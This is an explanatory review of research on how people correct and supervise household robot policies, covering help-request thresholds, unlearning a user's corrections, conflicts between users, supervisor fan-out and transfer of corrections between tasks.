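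*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on completed tasks rather than predicted outcomes. An added model estimates how far the policy's next action is from what an expert would do, and the robot requests an expert's action when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The researchers run the task with each candidate threshold, count the failures, and accept the threshold only if so few failures would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were at the permitted maximum. In simulation, this raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points.

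Counting real failures catches errors of every kind, but it takes many runs. Testing 20 thresholds on 80 cases each would take 1,600 runs, which is easy in simulation but impractical in a kitchen. The test is also strict. To keep the chance of accepting any bad threshold at 5% across all 20, we could conclude that a threshold's failure rate is no higher than 15% only if it failed at most 3 of its 80 runs.

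**New cases that resemble the calibration cases.** In the cup task, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy sampled new motions for the test but drew the instructions from the same list they had used for calibration. The cup results therefore don't show whether the threshold would work for a user who phrases instructions differently. In the simulated task, the test instructions were new.

The mix of cases also affects the 69th smallest score. When an instruction has two correct answers, they can't both have a probability above 0.50, so its score is at least 0.50. Nearly all the vague cases scored between 0.50 and 0.70, and nearly all the others scored below 0.50. Half of the 80 cases were vague, so the 69th smallest score came from a vague case.

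If only four of the 80 had been vague, that score would probably have been below 0.50. An option would then have needed a probability above 0.50 to stay in the set. Two options can't both exceed 0.50, so the robot would never have asked which bin to use. The 85% guarantee would still have held, because it is an average over all instructions and only 5% of them would have been vague. In a household that rarely gives vague instructions, the robot could therefore end up guessing every time it receives one.

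The 85% is also an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected, and a single set needs enough labelled examples to come close to it. With 80 examples, the true coverage typically differs from 85% by about four percentage points in either direction. With 400, as in KnowNo, it differs by about two. Ren and colleagues also adjust the threshold so that the target holds with 99% confidence for the set they collected.

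Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 examples for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. At the slower rate, 80 examples would take 48 minutes, plus the time the robot needs to work through each stage. Ren and colleagues suggest that users could provide the labels at home by telling the robot what they meant. A manufacturer could provide them instead, but its examples might not match how a given household talks or what it keeps on the counter.

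**Recalibration after the policy changes.** Learning from takeovers changes which motions the robot proposes, so the old threshold may no longer be right. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how badly calibration can fail after such a change, using a fixed world model and 192 recorded movements of a real arm. They calibrated the model's predictions to 90% coverage, then shifted the mix towards larger movements. Under the strongest shift, coverage fell to 55%.

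Giving more weight to the calibration cases that resembled the new movements restored coverage to about 91%. This requires examples of the new policy's actions but not labels for their outcomes. However, after reweighting, the 500 calibration samples were only as informative as 73. Mittal and Gupta also studied predictions one step ahead under a shift they had designed themselves, and a change of policy in a home would be harder to describe.

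A robot that chooses motions by their predicted results may cause such a shift even without learning. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that the robot ends up in the situations where the model predicted it would do well, and some of those predictions will be wrong. The paper recommends rechecking a model's confidence after each policy update. UPS recalibrates after learning, but if each recalibration needs a new set of labelled examples, some of the effort saved on watching the robot goes into labelling.

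### When the robot is wrong and doesn't ask

In the cup task, UPS with questions went ahead and failed in 3 of 40 trials, and correctly sought help in 6 others. After learning from takeovers, it succeeded more often overall, but it went ahead and failed in 6 of 40 and never sought help in a trial it couldn't complete. With so few trials, the increase from 3 to 6 could be chance. Still, 6 in 40 is 15%, exactly the error rate that the guarantee permits. At that rate, a household robot that does 20 tasks a day would fail without warning three times a day.

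A user who knows the robot will ask when it is unsure has good reason to stop watching. If the robot is then confidently wrong, the user misses the chance to correct it in time and may not find out until much later. A user of HG-DAgger would at least have been watching the arm, though people miss some errors even while watching.

The guarantee also counts all failures equally. Putting a clean cup in the dirty bin wastes a minute, while putting a metal bowl in the microwave could start a fire. A developer could set a much lower permitted error rate for tasks that might cause injury or damage, but the robot would then ask more questions.

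The robot may also make errors repeatedly with the same people. About one person in ten is left-handed. If the model gave left-handedness a probability of 0.10, the threshold of 0.30 would exclude it, and the robot would put the block in the right-hand hole without asking. It would be correct for about 90% of users, above the 85% target, but wrong every time for the rest. Users with unusual preferences are therefore most at risk of repeated errors when the robot decides when to ask, unless it remembers their earlier corrections.

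UPS also checks only two or three times per task, so a cup that slips while the arm is moving may go unnoticed until the next check. Continuous monitoring could help. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, describes a detector that monitors a world model's uncertainty during the run and flags likely failures without training on examples of failure. Such a detector could stop the arm and call the user, but it would still miss a smooth delivery to the wrong bin, because nothing about that motion looks unusual. Only the user can recognise that mistake, so the robot should accept a click or a push even when it hasn't asked for one.

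## Many users, many robots and many tasks

Most steering experiments pair one person with one robot on one task. In ordinary use, several people may correct the same robot, one person may supervise several robots, and a household may keep adding new tasks.

Adding users, robots or tasks creates different difficulties. Users may disagree, as when two housemates send the same bowl to different shelves. With several robots, two may get stuck at the same moment and need the same person's attention. More tasks mean more corrections, unless correcting the robot on one task helps with the next.

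Success with one kind of growth is therefore weak evidence about the others. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 robots sharing ten supervisors, but assumed that all the supervisors would give the same correction in the same situation. Its results can't show how a robot would cope with users who disagree. A robot that handled every dispute between housemates might still need someone beside it all day. A person who can supervise 20 towel-folding robots may have to start again when the robots move on to dishes.

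### Removing one person's corrections

A frozen policy that discards each correction after use leaves nothing to undo when a user moves out. But if the corrections train the policy, its operator may later have to remove one person's influence, because that person has withdrawn consent or taught the robot something harmful. In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (November 2026), Eshika Pathak and Leela Krishna tested whether such removal is possible.

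In the first of two simulated tasks, a robot picks up an object, carries it through a low or a high gap in a wall and puts it down in a goal area. In the second, an arm with three joints lifts an object over a block and places it on a shelf. The users were programs with fixed preferences. In the first task, user A preferred the low gap, while B and C preferred the high one. The three also differed over where to put the object, and C wanted the robot to move slowly.

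Each robot started with a policy trained on 200 demonstrations. The three users then took turns, each completing four sessions of ten attempts at the task. After every session, the software trained the policy for another 200 steps. Half of the training data came from the session that had just ended, a quarter from earlier sessions and a quarter from the original demonstrations.

Pathak and Krishna compared each removal method with a robot produced by rerunning the entire deployment without the removed user's sessions. Deleting the user's data would give a different result, because in the rerun other users see the robot behave differently and step in at different moments. A real operator can't make this comparison, since it would mean asking everyone else to repeat weeks of corrections.

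To measure how close two policies were, the researchers gave them the same 1,000 situations and averaged the difference between their actions. Because training is partly random, even two runs with identical users end up slightly different, so the researchers divided this average by the difference that randomness alone produces. A result of about 1 means the policies are about as close as two runs with identical users.

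When users corrected the robot by taking over, an ordered training log was enough to remove one user's influence on the policy. The software went back to the policy saved just before that person's first session and repeated every later update except theirs, in the original order and with the same random seeds. The resulting policy ended at 0.91 on the delivery task and 0.90 on the arm task, which is as close as training randomness allows.

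Deleting the person's data and retraining on everything else in one pass worked less well, ending at 1.30 on the delivery task. The researchers tested whether this was because the other users' corrections depended on the removed person. They had users correct the original robot in every session, so that nobody saw what anyone else had taught. One-pass retraining still ended at 1.30 on the delivery task, and on the arm task its error fell by only 26%.

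Most of the error came from losing the order of training. Replaying the same sessions in a shuffled order also moved the robot further from the goal. One-pass retraining shifted the robot towards whichever user came first in each round: A when the order was ABC, and C when it was CBA. An operator who deletes one housemate's data and retrains could therefore change the balance between the others without meaning to.

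### Why nudges are harder to undo

Some users in the study nudged the robot instead of taking over. The software executed and recorded a mixture of two actions:

*a* = (1 − α)*a*_robot + α*a*_user

Here *a*_robot is what the robot would have done, *a*_user is what the user wanted, and α is the correction strength.

A hypothetical example shows the problem with recording the mixture of the robot's action and the user's nudge. Let +1 mean steering fully towards the high gap and −1 fully towards the low one. User A has taught the robot to choose −1. User B wants +1 and nudges with a strength of 0.3, so the software records 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. This is logged as B's correction, although it points towards A's gap. If A had never taught the robot and it had been heading straight on, at 0, the same nudge would have been recorded as +0.3. Deleting A's data does not remove the −0.4, because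 it is stored under B's name.

Pathak and Krishna found no method that fully removed a person's influence at intermediate correction strengths. At a strength of 0.3, ordered replay ended at 1.50 on the delivery task and 1.69 on the arm task. One-pass retraining removed no more of the person's influence than leaving the policy alone. Replay succeeded on the delivery task at a strength of 0.1, where the nudges are very light, and at 0.8 and above, where they are almost takeovers.

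The researchers also tried rebuilding the corrections by adding each logged nudge to the action of the policy they were replaying, but this did worse than plain replay. They then gave the software each user's true preferred action, which no real operator would know. For strengths up to 0.3, this removed 43% to 64% of the error in the robot's preferences but barely changed how far its actions were from the goal. The remaining error came from the situations in which people had made their corrections. A had changed what the robot did, and so which situations B saw, and the log doesn't contain the corrections B would have given in other situations.

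The problem probably extends to systems that retrain on steered runs, as RoboPrompt does. A click contains none of the robot's action, but the motion that follows comes largely from the policy, which earlier users may have shaped. Storing the clicks along with the motions would keep a cleaner record of what each person asked for, though it wouldn't show what they would have asked of a different robot.

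### Habits that remain after a user leaves

An operator might stop using one user's feedback and continue training with the rest. One experiment tested this with a harmful user, H, who put objects down outside the goal area. The arm succeeded in 33% of attempts after learning from H and two other users, compared with 60% for an arm that had never learned from H. Once H left, the robot soon stopped putting objects in the wrong place, because every remaining user corrected it each time.

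H's choice of gap lasted longer in the delivery task, even when all the remaining users preferred the other gap. The table shows the extra share of trips through H's gap, compared with a robot that had never interacted with H.

| Further rounds without H | H's corrections still in storage | H's corrections deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 points | 66 points |
| 2 | 18 points | 2 points |
| 4 | 12 points | 0 points |
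| 8 | 10 points | 1 point |

The habit persisted because a quarter of each training batch came from earlier sessions, including H's. Deleting H's corrections from storage removed the habit almost completely. When the remaining users disagreed about the gap, the habit faded whether or not the researchers deleted anything.

Each person's corrections can be stored in a separate add-on network while the base policy stays frozen. Removing a user then means deleting one add-on, but this can make the remaining ones fail. On the arm task, deleting one add-on cut success from 76% to 2%, because each had trained while the others were active and they worked only in combination. For user profiles to be removable, each add-on would have to be trained without the others running.

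### Tracing who taught the robot what

An operator may also want to know which user caused a behaviour. Pathak and Krishna tested this with six users who had random preferences, looking at the robot's drop position, choice of gap and speed. They measured each user's true influence by rerunning the deployment without that user, then checked how well various methods ranked the users by influence from the log alone. A score of 1 means the correct order, and 0 means no relation to it.

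Removing each user by replay scored 0.25 with takeovers and 0.32 with nudges. Counting the corrections that pushed the robot towards the behaviour scored 0.24 with takeovers and 0.25 with nudges, and required no training, while replay took about 18,000 training steps. Replay was better at identifying the single most influential user, succeeding in 45% to 50% of cases compared with 17% for counting. When one of three users was clearly harmful, replay identified that person in 85% to 95% of runs. An operator could reasonably use such a log to look for a saboteur, but not to determine which of six well-meaning users taught the robot to drive too fast.

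The simulations don't show whether the results hold for real people, who are inconsistent, change their minds and mix takeovers with nudges. The policies were also small networks that received exact positions instead of camera images. The effects were small too. Even before any of a user's influence was removed, the policy was only 1 to 1.75 times as far from the goal as randomness would put it, so the conclusions depend on careful comparisons over 20 repeated runs. Noise may also explain part of the poor ranking scores, because the researchers calculated each user's true influence from a single rerun.

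### When users disagree

When users disagree about how to steer a frozen policy, the latest correction wins. If one housemate clicks on the sink and another then clicks on the microwave, the arm takes the bowl to the microwave. Combining the clicks wouldn't necessarily be fairer. If the software scores each position by adding its squared distances to the two points, the best-scoring position is halfway between them, where neither person wants the bowl.

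With separate profiles, the robot loads a person's preferences when it recognises that person. This assumes that whoever is using the robot has authority over the task. The assumption works for preferences such as how fast the robot hands over a cup, but not for where it puts the bowls, because two users may want the same bowls in different cupboards.

Profiles also need enough feedback from each person. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that individual feedback is usually too sparse and noisy, and that checking a separate policy for every user would be burdensome. In the United States, for example, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation.

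The alternative is to learn a few **representative rewards**, each of which scores how good a motion is for one group of users. Users label short recordings as good or bad. The software repeatedly assigns each user to the group whose reward best predicts their labels, then retrains each reward on its group's labels. Labels from outside the group also count a little, so that a very small group's reward isn't fitted to only a handful of labels. Finally, the software trains one policy per group.

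The researchers tested this on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users, who gave 50 or 100 labels each. They measured average satisfaction, the average among the least satisfied 30% of users, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is unequal. For example, two users at 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. With three or five groups, the method scored higher on all three measures than one policy for everyone or a separate model for each user.

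This is useful for a company that serves thousands of people with a few approved policies. The company can choose the number of groups, and each user gets the policy that suits their group. Two housemates in different groups would still have to decide which policy their robot runs.

Adapting to a new user from crowd feedback gives that user more say. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) starts with many people's choices between pairs of motions. For each choice, the software subtracts a numerical summary of the rejected motion from that of the preferred one. It then finds the main directions along which these differences vary, such as faster versus slower. A new user compares some pairs, and the software works out how much weight that person gives each direction. One version doesn't need to know who in the crowd gave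 which answer.

In a simulated reaching task, the researchers left some kinds of user out of the crowd and then tested the method on them. After 30 comparisons, the anonymous version predicted 94% of these users' further choices correctly. A new user can control only the differences that showed up in the crowd's answers. The robot also has to train a new policy for each person, so a user can't use this method to redirect it partway through a task.

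**Rules for settling conflicts** are the only approach here designed for two people who want different things from the same robot at the same time. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that tests older people for frailty. When a test goes wrong, either the caregiver or the patient may want to repeat it while the other refuses. The software represents each person's reasons and the robot's observations as arguments for or against each option.

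Every argument and option starts with a base score τ between 0 and 1, normally 0.5. For each option, the software adds up the strengths of the supporting arguments and subtracts those of the attacking ones to get *E*. The option's final strength is

σ = τ + (1 − τ)*E*²/(1 + *E*²) if *E* > 0

σ = τ − τ*E*²/(1 + *E*²) if *E* ≤ 0

In one of their examples, the caregiver gives two reasons for repeating the test, and the patient gives one reason against it, which is a lack of time. For repeating, *E* = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.6. Not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot decides to repeat the test. The patient then loses balance, which activates an argument about the risk of falling. This argument has a strength of 0.6 and lowers *E* for repeating to −0.1. The strength of repeating falls to 0.495, against 0.505 for not repeating, so the robot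 decides not to repeat the test.

The calculation is easy to inspect, but it favors people who give more reasons or rate their own reasons more highly. In a second example, a caregiver reverses the decision by lowering the score of one argument from 0.9 to 0.6. Civit and colleagues suggest adding a safeguard against users who manipulate the scores. They also warn that giving caregivers' arguments more weight because of their expertise could override the patient's autonomy.

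Equal weights don't fully protect that autonomy either. The researchers worked through every combination of arguments for the case where the caregiver wants to repeat the test and the patient doesn't. The robot sided with the caregiver in 13% of combinations, and in 39% when the researchers left out the arguments about falling. These are percentages of possible combinations, not of real patients, and the researchers haven't tested the system in a clinic. The method treats a patient's refusal to take a physical test as one consideration among several, though arguably it should be final.

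| Approach | Who has authority |
|---|---|
| Latest correction wins | Whoever corrected the robot last |
| Separate profiles | The person the robot recognises as its current user |
| Representative rewards | The company, which sets the number of groups, and then each group's pooled labels |
| Adapting from crowd feedback | The new user, within the range of the crowd's differences |
| Weighing arguments | Whoever writes the list of arguments and sets their scores |

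### How many robots can one person supervise?

The usual estimate is fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tie it to how long a robot can do without attention and how long each interaction takes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the standard formula:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

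Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to get it working well again. If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. During the nine minutes that one robot works alone, the person can help each of the other nine for a minute.

This is an upper limit that assumes the robots take turns perfectly. In practice, two may need help at once, and one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time WT to the interaction time:

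fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of one minute, the fan-out in the example falls from 10 to 5.5. With two minutes, it falls to 4.

The wait depends on how many robots the person already has. The table uses a standard queueing model of the same robots, in which the time between requests averages nine minutes, repair time averages one minute, and both vary randomly.

| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help | Share of time each robot is working |
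|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 86% |
| 7 | 64% | 1.0 minute | 82% |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 75% |

Ten robots still get more done in total than seven. But in a group of ten, a robot waits on average twice as long for help as the help takes. That wait may be acceptable for a robot folding towels but dangerous for one holding a hot pan. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators' performance became significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, that limit allows only seven robots.

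Besides waiting in a queue, a robot waits for a person to notice that it needs help and to work out what has happened. Cummings and Mitchell had people supervise four simulated military drones, and including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67%. The largest cause was the operator's failure to notice that a drone needed attention. Even with a highly automated system that should have reduced the queues, the prediction fell by 36%. Household robots differ from drones, but a person helping one robot when another interrupts must also look at an unfamiliar scene and decide what to do.

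More recent figures show how far a realistic number of robots might fall below the ideal. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how long a single robot ran while learning each of four tasks and how long a person spent intervening. On a test-tube task, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help, so ten such robots would occupy one person 31% of the time. On a task with a disk, ten robots would occupy the person 8.5% of the time. With the same times, the simple fan-out formula gives about 33 robots for the test tubes and 118 for the disk. The paper estimates the workload only for ten robots, and warns that averages don't limit how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits.

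### Evidence from robot fleets

Hoque and colleagues studied how to divide people's attention when a fleet of robots shares one policy and learns from every correction. Their best method sends people first to robots that have stopped and need someone to reset them, then to robots for which the policy's choice of action is uncertain, and then to those at risk of getting stuck. Measured by the fleet's completed tasks relative to the human time spent, this method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives.

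The supervisors in the large simulations were programs. The researchers also assumed that people always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly, which leaves out the delays that mattered most in the drone study. In a real test with two remote people and four arms pushing blocks, the advantage was small. One reason may be that people choose freely between equally good pushes, so a robot trained on their choices looks uncertain even when it doesn't need help.

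The measure also doesn't account for who has to wait. Early in training, the method leaves stopped robots idle so that people can spend their time on more informative corrections. That is sensible in a warehouse where one company owns all the robots, but the owner of an idle household robot would have reason to complain.

*ARMADA* tested real robots with software that compares each run with the closest human demonstration and sends a help request when the two differ too much. Requests wait in a queue, and the next free operator takes the oldest. If the robot has disturbed the scene, for example by tipping over a cup of marbles, it moves back to an earlier position while a person restores the objects.

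The detector was right nearly 95% of the time on average across four tasks. It was less reliable in a further comparison on hanging up a mug, missing about 22% of failed runs and giving false alarms in about 18% of successful ones. After two rounds of retraining, the share of human intervention fell by 23 percentage points, compared with 9 points for a method that needs someone to watch full time. Running three robots for 20 minutes produced more than twice as many corrections as running one.

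These results suggest that one person could look after more robots as the policy improves. They don't show how many, because the experiments didn't measure how long robots waited for help as the group grew. Resetting the scene also requires someone in the room, which limits what a remote operator can do for a robot in somebody's kitchen.

*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) more directly measured the effect of sharing one person among several robots. The person gave brief guidance to robots moving objects in cluttered scenes. Guiding four robots at once cut the maximum operator time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25. But planning took slightly longer, fewer runs succeeded, and the system waited an average of 15 seconds for the person.

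In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), 12 people helped two robots collect six pieces of trash in a space laid out like a home. When a robot got stuck, it requested help. The participant then drove it remotely and described in words what had changed, so that the planning software could continue from there.

In 25 minutes, the robots collected an average of 2.7 pieces when people drove them throughout, 1.6 when they could ask for help, and none without help. The difference between full remote control and help on request was not statistically significant. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the three conditions either, so having robots ask for help did not clearly make the helper's job feel easier. Everyone did the conditions in the same order, starting with full control, so practice and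 fatigue may have affected the results.

### When the operator works for a company

Hoque and colleagues list Amazon, Waymo and Zoox among the companies whose robots or vehicles call on remote staff when they get stuck. The same arrangement could spare a household much of the watching and correcting that steering requires. The owner would instead have to pay for the service, wait for help and give up some privacy.

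A professional operator can free a jammed gripper faster than most owners but doesn't know which shelf the household uses for its bowls. If the operator puts the bowls on the most likely shelf, the company's records will show a completed task even if the owner keeps them on another. A company could send questions about preferences to the owner and only physical failures to its staff.

The distinction matters even more if the corrections train a policy that all customers share. In the set-up used by Hoque and colleagues, every robot runs the same policy and every correction changes it. This helps when a correction shows how to grip a wet glass, but a correction that reflects one family's wish to keep glasses on the floor, out of reach of a shaky hand, could make the robot worse for everyone else. Assuming that all supervisors would act alike leaves this problem out.

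Remote operators also need to see into the home. A robot may get stuck in a bedroom, or while a visitor who hasn't consented to being seen is in view. How much the operator sees depends partly on the kind of input the robot needs. Driving an arm remotely requires live video, but the owner could answer "left bin or right bin?" on a phone without showing the room to anyone. Steering uses simple input like this to save effort, and it may also protect privacy.

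Records of past corrections are a further risk. The log used to remove a user by replay contains that user's corrections, and every policy saved after their first session has learned from them. Pathak and Krishna therefore advise deleting that user's log entries and those policies after the replay. They also tested whether someone could tell from a policy which corrections it had learned from. A score of 0.5 means no trace is visible. Scores were close to 0.5 on the delivery task but reached 0.59 on the arm task when users nudged the robot. They didn't test large policies trained on camera images, which might retain much more.

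With remote staff, it is also less clear whose data the company should remove, because the operator makes the correction but the robot records it in a customer's home. If that customer leaves, a replay would have to omit every session from that home, whichever operator was involved, and then repeat all later training for the whole fleet. Nudges recorded in other homes could still carry some of the departed customer's influence, because the robots there would have been running the shared policy trained on that customer's data.

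Removing names from the data only partly protects users' privacy. The crowd method from Kalra and colleagues can learn without knowing who gave each answer, which suits comparisons between standard recordings. But a video of someone's kitchen may identify its owner even without a name attached.

### Does correcting one task help with others?

A user who gives a robot a new task will need to make fewer corrections if earlier ones carry over. Some should carry over easily, such as "keep liquids away from electronics", which applies to coffee, soup and watering the plants. Others, such as "the blue bowls go on the top shelf", help only with putting away bowls.

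Suppose each task needs two corrections of its own and one that applies to every task in the house. Without carry-over, *n* tasks need 3*n* corrections. If the robot remembers the general one, they need 2*n* + 1, so the total falls from 60 to 41 for 20 tasks and from 300 to 201 for 100 tasks. Carry-over removes at most a third of the corrections here, and the total still grows with every new task. The reduction would be larger in a home where more of the user's wishes apply to every task.

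A direct test would correct a robot on one task, then compare the number of corrections it needs on a different task with the number needed by an otherwise identical robot that was never corrected. The experiments on lasting corrections come close to this but measure something else. In ARMADA, robots learned to fold towels in three scenes with different distracting objects, and retraining then improved their success in a fourth scene. That shows transfer between scenes of a single task. ARMADA's failure detector also needs demonstrations of each task, so the robot can't call for help on a new task until someone has demonstrated it.

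RoboPrompt's users had to give fewer corrections after retraining, but the researchers tested only tasks that the training data covered. PreferenceFlow and CorrectVLA treat each task separately. Stored rules like OopsieRecover's look the most promising for carrying a preference between tasks, because software can check whether a rule about liquids applies to soup. But if the robot has wrongly concluded that everything should keep to the left, a stored rule could spread that mistake to other tasks too.

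Kalra and colleagues measured how well a robot can learn what a new user wants as the number of possible tasks grows. In a simulated kitchen, each user wanted one job done, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle.

| Possible tasks | Choices predicted correctly (anonymous crowd) | Wanted task completed (anonymous crowd) | Wanted task completed (crowd identities known) |
|---|---|---|---|
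| 2 | 90% | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 83% | 24% | 80% |
| 4 | 72% | 5% | 66% |

Personalising the robot became harder with each added task, even though the kitchen had only four. Knowing who had given which answer helped a lot, so the user's interest in a capable robot conflicts somewhat with the crowd's interest in anonymity. The table also shows that predicting a user's choices is much easier than acting on them. With four possible tasks and an anonymous crowd, the software correctly predicted nearly three-quarters of users' choices between two motions, but the robot completed the task they wanted only one time in twenty.
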